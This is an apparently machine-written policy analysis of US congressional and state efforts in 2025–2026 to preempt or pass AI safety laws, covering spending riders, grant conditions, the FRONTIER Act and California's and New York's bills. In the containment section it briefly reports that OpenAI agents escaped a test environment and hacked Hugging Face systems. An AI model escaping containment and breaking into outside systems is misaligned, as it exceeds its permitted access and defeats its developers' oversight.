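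Limitation riders restrain federal agencies, so they can do little to a state that enforces its AI laws with its own money, as California does. Anyone who wants to override state AI laws through a spending bill needs something stronger, either an ordinary legal provision or a condition on grants. Limitation riders are more useful to supporters of state laws, who could use one to stop federal agencies from challenging those laws.

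### How the wording gets around the rules

House Rule XXI and Senate Rule XVI bar most "legislative" provisions, which make or change law, from general spending bills. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) explains that limitations, which deny money for a particular purpose, escape the ban because Congress may authorize an activity without being obliged to pay for it. Refusing the money therefore does not change the law.

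Whether an amendment is allowed can depend on its phrasing. During debate on a spending bill for fiscal 1910, the chair of the House ruled out an amendment requiring the government to buy American-made materials, then allowed a version that barred spending the bill's money on any other materials.

A limitation also cannot waive a law, give officials new duties or change their discretion under other laws. A clause denying the Commerce Department money to test AI models would probably qualify as a limitation. A clause denying grants to states until the department decides whether their AI laws are too burdensome probably would not, because that decision would be a new duty.

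These rules apply only if a member objects, and the House usually adopts a special rule that waives objections to the bill's text. In the Senate, if the House has put legislative language in the bill, a senator can argue that an amendment is germane to that language, and the Senate decides the question by simple majority. Any legislative provision enacted this way has the full force of law. A preemption clause could therefore become law in a spending bill if the leaders wanted it there and had the votes.

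Ordinary House members have a harder time adding limitations to spending bills on the floor, because they now usually have to get them past the Rules Committee first. Restrictive special rules covered about 30% of spending bills from the early twentieth century to 2010 and about 90% over the next eight years, according to McKissick.

A limitation normally lasts for one fiscal year, because it applies only to the money in that year's act. If Congress leaves it out of the next act, the agency can go ahead with the activity it blocked. When Congress misses its deadline and temporarily extends old funding, the old riders usually continue too.

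### What limitation riders do to agencies

In *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, the political scientist Jason MacDonald (2013) searched spending laws for clauses beginning with "no" or "none". He identified 105 distinct riders that stopped agencies from issuing or carrying out regulations between 1989 and 2009. The riders lasted 4.9 years on average, with a median of two years. A few lasted much longer, such as one that blocked new eligibility rules for the Indian Health Service from 1988 until at least 2009. Since some riders were still in force when the study ended, the true average was probably higher.

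Some riders hold a policy in place while Congress works on a permanent law. In 1999, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed charging pesticide makers more for safety tests. For five fiscal years in a row, Congress denied the agency the money to finish that regulation, then set the fees by law in 2004.

A rider can also change policy without becoming law. In 2001, the House voted to stop the Transportation Department from processing applications by Mexican trucking companies to operate in the United States. President Bush threatened a veto. Negotiators removed the rider, but the final bill included $140 million for inspection stations and set safety standards for the trucks.

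*Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (MacDonald 2010) argues that riders give congressional majorities more influence over agencies than scholars had recognized. Congress passed more riders under divided government, when the president's party did not control Congress. A later study found that once one party controlled both branches, Congress became 40% to 72% more likely to drop a rider in a given year, depending on the statistical model.

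The evidence that riders survive when divided government continues is weaker. The estimated chance of losing a rider fell by 26% to 28%, but only after MacDonald controlled for other factors, and even then the result was only borderline statistically significant. He attributes the weak result to some riders disappearing because Congress and the agency have reached a deal. The truck case shows that this happens. But if a rider's survival and its disappearance can both be evidence of congressional power, duration alone is not a very good test of the theory.

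### Riders, grant conditions and report guidance

Congress can influence AI policy through money in several ways, and they differ a lot in legal force.

| Tool | What it does | Legal force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation rider | Denies a federal agency money for a stated purpose | Binding, normally for one fiscal year | A 2026 proposal to deny agencies money for preempting state AI laws |
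| Condition on grants | Gives states money if they agree to do something, or to stop | Binding on states that accept the money | The June 2025 proposal to tie broadband money to a pause in enforcing AI laws |
| Guidance in a committee report | Tells an agency how the committees expect it to spend money | Usually not legally binding | "Up to" $10 million for the federal AI standards center |

The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that guidance in committee reports does not by itself bind an agency. Agencies mostly follow it anyway, because the same committees will write their next budget.

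The first two tools can overlap. The Congressional Research Service says the House may deny money to recipients who lack certain qualifications, and a state can be a recipient. According to Congress.wiki, Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, filed such an amendment to a fiscal 2026 bill to keep that bill's money from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. A similar clause about AI laws would work as a condition on grants even if it began with "none of the funds".

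### AI in the fiscal 2026 and 2027 spending bills

In January 2026, Maxine Waters, a California Democrat, tried to protect state AI laws with a limitation rider. Her *Amendment to the Financial Services and General Government and National Security* (Waters, 2026) proposed barring agencies from using money from that spending act "to preempt State law with respect to the regulation of artificial intelligence".

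The House never voted on Waters's amendment. House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 7006* (2026) lists it as submitted but not among the amendments that the Rules Committee allowed on the floor. The committee did allow a Republican amendment to strip funding from the staff of two federal judges. The House adopted the special rule 213–210, so Waters could not offer her amendment during the debate.

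Her rider would have had a limited effect anyway. It might have stopped the Federal Communications Commission, which that act funds, from overriding state AI laws. But the Justice and Commerce Departments, which have the main roles in President Trump's campaign against those laws, get their money from the Commerce, Justice and Science bill. Members filed dozens of amendments to the fiscal 2026 package containing that bill, but none on Congress.wiki's list concerned AI.

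No member appears to have formally offered a rider overriding state AI laws to the fiscal 2026 spending bills. Such a rider would have faced much the same obstacles as in the defense bill, including the need for Democratic votes in the Senate. Negotiators were also removing partisan riders on a large scale. *Democrats Eliminate Every Single Extreme Republican Policy Rider from Appropriations Package*, from the office of Rep. Bobby Scott, counts more than 140 Republican provisions that did not make it into the Commerce, Justice and Science package. The count comes from the party claiming credit for the removals, but it gives an idea of how many riders were competing for inclusion.

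One of the House committee's riders concerned the same broadband program that Cruz had wanted to use for the AI moratorium. Under the rider, the Commerce Department "shall not approve" state plans that required or encouraged internet companies to offer particular rates, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Appropriations Passes FY26 Budget Impacting NTIA*. Because the rider gave an agency a direct order and didn't just withhold money, it looks like the kind of provision that needs a waiver. If Scott is right that every Republican rider was removed, this one was too. A preemption rider could have used the same form, with AI laws in place of internet rates.

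The final fiscal 2026 package did include guidance on AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The statement accompanying the bill, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million to expand its AI work through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The second amount is only a ceiling, so NIST could spend nothing on the expansion and stay within it. Trump signed the act on January 23, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

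In June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill by Jay Obernolte to give the center a permanent basis in law, Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Like the defense policy bill, it would not provide the money, so the center would still depend on each year's spending bill.

For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce, Justice and Science bill 32–28 on party lines (Picon, 2026, *House panel OKs funding bill with NOAA, science cuts*). It approved its $1.07 trillion defense spending bill 34–27 after adding language to scrutinize data centers (E&E News, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Neither vote suggests that either bill could pass the Senate unchanged.

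The Senate's defense spending bill was still a committee draft on November 15, more than six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026)). Rules on military AI could still be added to the spending package at that stage, but the defense policy bill is a more natural place for them. A limitation rider can stop the Pentagon from buying a particular weapon, but it is poorly suited to setting testing standards, which require officials to do something new.

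Limitation riders may matter more for AI after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers while Trump remains president. MacDonald's findings suggest that Congress will then pass more of them. An obvious candidate is a version of the Waters rider in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill that could stop the Justice Department from suing states. Democrats would still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. He might accept the rider to keep the government open, or he might veto the bill over the rider even if that caused a shutdown.

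### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025, four days after negotiators released a defense bill without preemption. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but this one directed agencies to use existing legal powers and federal money against state AI laws. That was a way to pursue preemption without another vote in Congress.

The executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to review existing state laws and refer those it considered "onerous" to the Justice Department's task force for possible lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast. The task force could argue that a state law conflicted with federal rules or interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce. The first argument would often be difficult because there is no general federal AI law. The second became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld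 a California law on pork production that mostly affected farms in other states.

The threat to withhold money was more immediate. The administration had cut the cost of the broadband program's projects, leaving states and territories with about $21 billion they would not need to build networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*. A draft of the order that circulated in November would have withheld this money from states with too many AI rules. The signed order threatened both broadband money and other federal grants.

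Split equally among the 50 states, the leftover money would come to $420 million each, about half of what Cruz's critics said his June 2025 proposal had put at risk. A state could lose this money and keep its planned networks, so refusing to change its AI laws would do less harm, though the money is still a lot to give up for a law that might cover only a few companies.

Six months later, there was no sign that the administration had sued a state under the order or withheld any money, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). Without a lawsuit or withheld money, courts had little to rule on. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevented fraud or protected consumers and children, which probably reduced the number of immediate conflicts.

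State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans. In Illinois, a bill requiring independent audits of large AI developers reached the governor with almost unanimous support. Its sponsor dismissed Trump's threat, saying the state was "pretty independent".

This is good evidence that the order did not stop states from legislating, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because some states might have passed stricter laws without it. The order was probably not the main cause of state lawmakers' move toward narrower bills, because governors had already been vetoing or derailing broader ones they thought were too hard on the industry.

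Opponents in the Senate introduced a bill to deny funds for carrying out the order. As a separate bill, it had little chance under a Republican majority. A limitation rider could deny the same funds for a year at a time and would be harder to veto.

### What the Constitution allows

The Constitution lets Congress offer states money on conditions, including conditions about things it could not order them to do. The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld the condition and set out several requirements:

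- The spending must serve the general welfare, a point on which courts defer heavily to Congress.
- Congress must state the condition clearly, so that states know what they are accepting.
- The condition must relate to the federal interest in the program.
- It must not require states to violate the Constitution.
- The offer must not be so coercive that, in the Court's words, "pressure turns into compulsion".

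South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget, which the Court considered mild encouragement. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found a condition too coercive for the first time. The Affordable Care Act had required states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could have lost all its existing Medicaid money, which made up more than 10% of the average state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head". The Court ruled that Congress could withhold the new Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the program, but not their existing Medicaid money.

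A condition on state AI laws could probably meet these requirements if Congress wrote it clearly and attached it to a modest amount of new money. Its weakest point would be its connection to the program being funded. The drinking age in *Dole* was obviously related to highway safety, but a state law on AI in hiring has little to do with laying fiber-optic cable. Supporters could argue that AI services give people a reason to want faster internet. The Supreme Court has been lenient about such connections, so this objection alone might not succeed.

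The amount matters too. For a state with an annual budget of $60 billion, losing $420 million once would cost 0.7% of a year's spending, which is far closer to *Dole* than to *NFIB*. Losing $849 million would cost 1.4%, still far below 10%. But a state that had already received a commitment could also object that Congress was using existing money to enforce a new demand. The Senate parliamentarian made much the same distinction between new and existing money in her June 2025 ruling on the moratorium, though she was applying a budget rule and not the Constitution.

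A more basic problem with the executive order is that Congress did not write its condition. The 2021 law that created the broadband program contains no warning that states could lose money over their AI laws. The Commerce Department can argue that the law gives it discretion over how states use leftover money. A court would have to decide whether that discretion covers a subject Congress never mentioned, and the states would have the better argument. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from sanctuary jurisdictions without authorization from Congress.

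Other grants would need separate analysis, since some statutes give agencies much more freedom to choose recipients. Threatening many grants at once would put more pressure on states, but it would also strengthen their claim of coercion and make it harder to show that AI laws were related to each program. Congress could give the administration clear authority by writing the condition into a statute, but the Senate refused to do that in July 2025.

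## State-law preemption as the price of a federal AI bill

The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In 2026, two House members instead proposed an exchange in which Congress would override some state laws and regulate the largest AI developers itself. Supporters of such an offer call it a fair trade, while opponents tend to call the preemption clause a poison pill.

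People use "poison pill" both for wrecking amendments, which are meant to defeat a bill, and for killer amendments, which would cost a bill the votes it needs to pass.

### Telling a trade from a poison pill

Outsiders can't observe motives, but they can ask four questions about a contested clause:

- Who proposed it? A member who has spent a year writing a bill probably wants it to pass. A member who has spent the year attacking the bill probably does not.
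- Do its backers vote for the final bill? Someone who wins a clause and then votes against the bill containing it may have wanted the clause only for the damage it would do.
- Does it gain more votes than it loses?
- Would its backers accept a narrower version? A member who wants uniform rules for large AI developers should be willing to settle for a clause covering only those rules. A member who wants to defeat the bill has little use for a clause that drives fewer supporters away.

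The answers can mislead. Powell was probably sincere in 1956, but his amendment probably killed the school bill anyway. A backer may also vote against the final bill because of some other change. Accepting a narrower clause is better evidence of good faith than refusing one is of bad faith, because hard bargainers often refuse until the last day.

Only the vote count can show whether a clause is a killer or a saving amendment, and the answer can differ between chambers. Suppose an AI bill without preemption has 205 votes in the House and 61 in the Senate. Adding preemption gains 30 House votes and loses 12, so the bill passes the House with 223. In the Senate it gains four votes and loses six, leaving 59, one too few to end debate.

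Even a trade offered in good faith can hurt people who rely on state laws if the federal rules override those laws without replacing their protections.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, who has called the 2025 moratorium a messaging amendment, released a draft of the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members of each party. The draft is 269 pages long and has titles on frontier AI (the most advanced models), the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

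The draft's main safety duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which it defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

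Developers would also have to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators and hire private verification organizations to check whether their plans reduced the risks enough. The federal AI standards center would license these organizations. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, puts the center's proposed budget at $100 million a year, five times the amount in the separate bill that the House Science Committee approved that month.

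In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies used AI, and their general laws, such as those on civil rights and privacy, would remain in force. How fair the exchange was depends on which state law is considered.

| State law | What would replace it |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Similar federal duties, which state attorneys general could help enforce |
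| California AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Federal transparency duties for frontier developers only |
| Part of California SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content | Voluntary federal standards |

The draft offered a fairly even trade on the frontier safety laws. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them, although Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The office defended overriding the training-data law on the grounds that the law applied to start-ups and open-source developers as well as large companies. The draft would also replace a mandatory watermarking rule with a voluntary one, so supporters of the mandatory rule would get little in return.

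In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, gave two main reasons for a single standard: AI's risks cross state lines, and a framework written by both parties would be more likely to survive a change of government. They acknowledged that many state efforts reflected "serious work". Trahan's office added that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject.

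The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had fought the moratorium, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the draft left oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass AI protections (Insurance Journal, 2026).

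In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), who had analyzed the moratorium for the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption made it "net-negative as written". He wanted Congress to fix the bill, which suggests he did not think the preemption clause was written to kill it.

The preemption clause was almost certainly not a wrecking amendment, because the people who proposed it had written the rest of the bill and Trahan was taking criticism at home for it. It is less clear whether the clause gained votes. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry groups as well as from civil society and labor. The industry opposition was a bad sign, because preemption was supposed to be the part that industry wanted. Axios' *What's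 inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was also skeptical of strict requirements on companies. In June, preemption seems to have lost the sponsors support among Democrats without gaining them much elsewhere.

### The cybersecurity extension

The draft also carried provisions less closely related to AI safety, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* called it "a grab bag, not an omnibus". One provision would have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, through fiscal 2035. Objections to the agency that administers federal cyber defense had helped delay a long-term renewal of that law. Another provision would have raised maximum fines for some kinds of fraud.

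The cybersecurity extension was close to being a rider on the AI bill. It might have attracted companies that wanted the law renewed, but it could also have brought the dispute over the cyber agency into an already contentious bill. The 269-page draft still needed supporters and was not a must-pass bill, so there was little reason to expect it to get a stalled measure through Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

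Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It reworked the parts of the draft dealing with the Commerce Department, so it presumably dropped the cybersecurity extension.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules cover |
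| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| Who is covered | Heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Tiers by size, with coverage tied to AI research spending |
| Lead federal official | Director of the AI standards center | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

The bill kept the audits, the published safety frameworks and the incident reports, and gave the government a way to halt a model's deployment. Its narrower preemption clause would let states keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing.

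The narrower clause won over at least one opponent. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had objected that the June version would stop states from passing even light rules on AI transparency. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, the July version addressed the group's main concern, and the group endorsed the bill. This is good evidence that the sponsors were bargaining in earnest, since giving up part of the clause to gain support would make no sense if they had wanted the bill to fail.

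Many other groups praised the changes. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he thought it would be hard to pass. The advocacy group Encode AI found it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Trahan's office chose favorable statements, but several of those it quoted still asked for changes.

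ARI remained unconvinced. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption but also made it permanent, by giving the new clause no expiry date. The clause would take effect immediately, while the market for private audits would take years to develop. ARI also feared that loose drafting could extend the clause to state laws on AI safety for patients and consumers. It objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and let the developer of a dangerous model make the initial decision on releasing it.

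The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, shared the concern about timing and wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Whether a sponsor accepts this condition would be a useful further test of the sponsor's aims. A sponsor who wants one set of rules loses little by waiting, but one who mainly wants fewer rules would lose the years when neither state nor federal rules applied.

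*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) includes a statement from each of the six sponsors. Two Democrats made the case against state rules. Scott Peters of California complained of a "fifty-state patchwork", and Trahan praised a "single, clear national standard". None of the three Republicans mentioned state laws. Perhaps the Democrats had more need to explain their support. Still, it would be too simple to call preemption a Republican demand that Democrats reluctantly accepted.

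Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, came closest to describing the bill as a worthwhile compromise. He called it "not perfect" but said Congress needed a bill that could pass and become law.

### The containment proposal and the bill's progress

The week the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Subramanyam called for new language on containment, or keeping an AI system inside the environment its developer has set for it. He also wanted the committee to mark up the bill in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

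Subramanyam was a sponsor of the bill and was trying to speed it up, so his proposal was not a wrecking amendment. An AI system breaking out of a test is a simple enough subject for a killer amendment, but it was not clear that the proposal would drive supporters away. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and fellow sponsor, had cited the same incident as a reason to pass the bill, so she seemed unlikely to object to the subject. Others might have accepted a duty to report escapes more readily than a strict technical requirement.

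The idea did not come to a vote. The House had referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

By early December, there was no sign that either chamber had voted on the FRONTIER Act. On November 19, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of an updated version of the bill and promised the full text later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

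### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a competing bill that Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, had been sharing with congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and relied on independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

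Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The June draft of the Great American AI Act used nearly the same figures to define the risks that a developer had to plan for, rather than the danger the government had to show before it could stop a release.

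Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the draft might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is under current law, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules later. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the reaction put Anthropic on the defensive.

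Anthropic replied that it had publicly advocated the same ideas since June, and a spokesperson called them "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that policymakers had asked to see the ideas as a bill and that the draft left out some things the company eventually wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft bill is a request and not a full wish list, but thought this request conceded too much for an opening position.

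A company has no vote in Congress, so one substitute for the question about final votes is whether the company would still support the safety rules if preemption were removed. Anthropic's response to the leak doesn't settle this, but it offers some evidence about whether the company would support narrower preemption. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, though the revised text will be better evidence than the promise.

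The draft is easier to understand as a rival to the FRONTIER Act than as a poison pill. A member who wants to vote for an AI safety bill but finds audits and licensed evaluators too strict could support the weaker text instead. If enough members did so, the draft would have the same effect as a weakening amendment, though nobody had offered one. Anthropic may not have intended that, but its intent would matter little to supporters of the stronger bill if they lost their majority to the weaker one.

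### Preemption in child-safety bills

Child online safety bills are also attractive places to put a preemption clause because they are popular. In late 2025, Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee objected that some of the child-safety bills before the committee would override stronger state laws.

The full committee took up several of these bills on March 5, 2026 (CongressDocket, *Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills*, 2026). A children's privacy bill had already left its subcommittee by only 14–10. The App Store Accountability Act passed the full committee 26–23, while five energy bills at the same markup passed unopposed (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Full Committee Markup Recap*). The narrow votes suggest that members disagreed on the details even though the subject was popular, but they don't show how many members objected to preemption rather than something else.

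A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Whether a bill's sponsors would accept a floor is a simple test of their aims. A sponsor who mainly wants to protect children in states with weak laws should accept one, while a sponsor who mainly wants to spare companies from following different rules in each state has a reason to insist on a ceiling. That second aim is legitimate, and pursuing it may even make the bill easier to pass, but opponents can then fairly ask what children in the stricter states get in return.

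### What the 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November, but Republicans kept control until January through a lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of a new Congress. News From The States' *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill, lengthy to-do list* (2026) put the session at five weeks. For preemption, the election mattered mainly because it changed what each party could expect if no bill passed before January.

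Suppose Democrats gain 10 points from federal testing rules and Republicans lose 4. Republicans gain *p* points from preemption, and Democrats lose the same amount. A deal combining the two then gives Democrats 10 − *p* and Republicans *p* − 4, and each side accepts only if its total is at least what it expects from waiting.

| | Democrats expect from waiting | Republicans expect from waiting | Values of *p* both accept |
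|---|---|---|---|
| Before the election | 2 | 2 | 6 to 8 |
| After it, if Republicans expect to lose ground | 5 | 0 | 4 to 5 |
| After it, if Republicans rely on a veto | 5 | 2 | None |

If both parties agree that the election strengthened Democrats, they can still make a deal, but with less preemption. If Republicans instead think President Trump's veto protects them as well as before, Democrats will accept a preemption level of at most 5 while Republicans want at least 6, so nothing passes.

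The real situation in late 2026 had elements of both. Democrats planned bills on independent testing, liability for AI companies and electricity costs from data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). From January they would also be able to keep a preemption bill off the floor, so Republicans who wanted preemption had a reason to settle before then, while Democrats had a reason to wait.

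AI companies had their own reason to want a federal bill soon. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal had divided the industry. As states add requirements like this, companies that want uniform rules have more to gain from a federal law, so they should be willing to accept a stricter one.

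But Trump would remain president, and he had repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expected stiff opposition from his administration. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so Democrats who turned down a deal in December could spend two years passing bills that never became law. If they recognized this, they would have valued waiting less than the size of their victory suggested.

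Democrats would at least control better legislative vehicles. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that they could try to put AI rules into the bills Congress must pass each year, and that legislation was much more likely than people expected. He also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Safety rules attached to a must-pass bill would be a rider, and would face the same obstacles in the Senate and at the White House as a limitation rider protecting state laws.

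Little of this bargaining was visible in the final weeks of the session. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had said in September that passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the elections and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He planned to ask the Senate to pass by unanimous consent his own bill, which would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" controlled by the companies. Republican leaders also faced a funding deadline and a farm bill. Nobody appears to have publicly tried to pass preemption after the elections, either alone or inside another bill.

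Trahan published a summary in November and left the full text for later, which suggests that she was preparing mainly for the new Congress. Smith expected that the elections could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws. The updated FRONTIER Act should give better evidence of why the earlier versions included preemption. With Democrats in charge of the House schedule, Trahan will depend less on House Republicans to bring her bill to a vote. If she keeps the preemption clause, she probably believes in a national standard or thinks the bill needs one to get through the Senate and past the president. If she drops it, the reaction of her three Republican co-sponsors will show how much their support depended on it.

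## The same tactics in US states, the UK and the EU

State legislatures wrote most of the AI rules that Congress has argued about overriding. Several of the best-known bills lost much of their content before becoming law, because a governor who could veto them wanted changes.

### What California and New York gave up

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or the development of biological weapons. In August 2024 its author, state senator Scott Wiener, accepted a set of weakening amendments, some of which Anthropic had proposed. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* describe the main changes:

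- The bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division to oversee the industry. A smaller board took over a few of its tasks.
- Developers no longer had to report safety test results under threat of perjury. They would submit ordinary statements instead.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to make models safe, where the earlier text had asked for "reasonable assurance" of safety.
- The text no longer named full shutdown or deletion of a model among the orders a court could give.
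- Researchers who spent less than $10 million adapting an open-source model no longer counted as its developers.

The Assembly passed the weaker bill 49–15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate agreed 30–9 on August 29, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later (dates from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*). Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate vote was large enough, but the Assembly vote was five short of the 54 needed.

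Newsom rejected the bill, objecting in his veto message that it singled out models by cost and size regardless of their uses. Wiener's August amendments had made concessions to critics in the industry and the legislature but left that approach in place.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025). In December, Governor Kathy Hochul sent back a version with the whole text crossed out. The replacement was almost word for word SB 53, the milder safety law that California had adopted after the veto, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers refused the changes.

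New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in its next session. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms on December 19. In her approval message, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

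The rewritten law covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a smaller company can train a very expensive model without being covered. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the law has lower fines than the original and omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. But AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the amendments. Lawmakers kept a rule that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

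Hochul got less than the setter model from earlier suggests she should have. Suppose the sponsors' ideal is 80 on the 0–100 scale of strictness, hers is 50, and a veto leaves the state at 10. The sponsors would rather have 50 than 10, so she can insist on 50. According to City & State (2025), she at first treated her proposal as a best offer, but legislative leaders got her to strengthen it. A veto would probably have hurt her too, since she would have had to explain rejecting a bill that both chambers had passed.

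The order of events also gave lawmakers a chance to break the agreement. Hochul signed the strong text first, and it would have remained law if the legislature had never passed the chapter amendments. But the Senate approved them 58–1 in January 2026, and Hochul signed them in March. Lawmakers presumably kept their word because she would decide whether to sign all their other bills, so the 58 votes are poor evidence that senators preferred the weaker act.

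### Colorado's delays

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024. It would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take steps to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations" and then spent two years urging lawmakers to change it.

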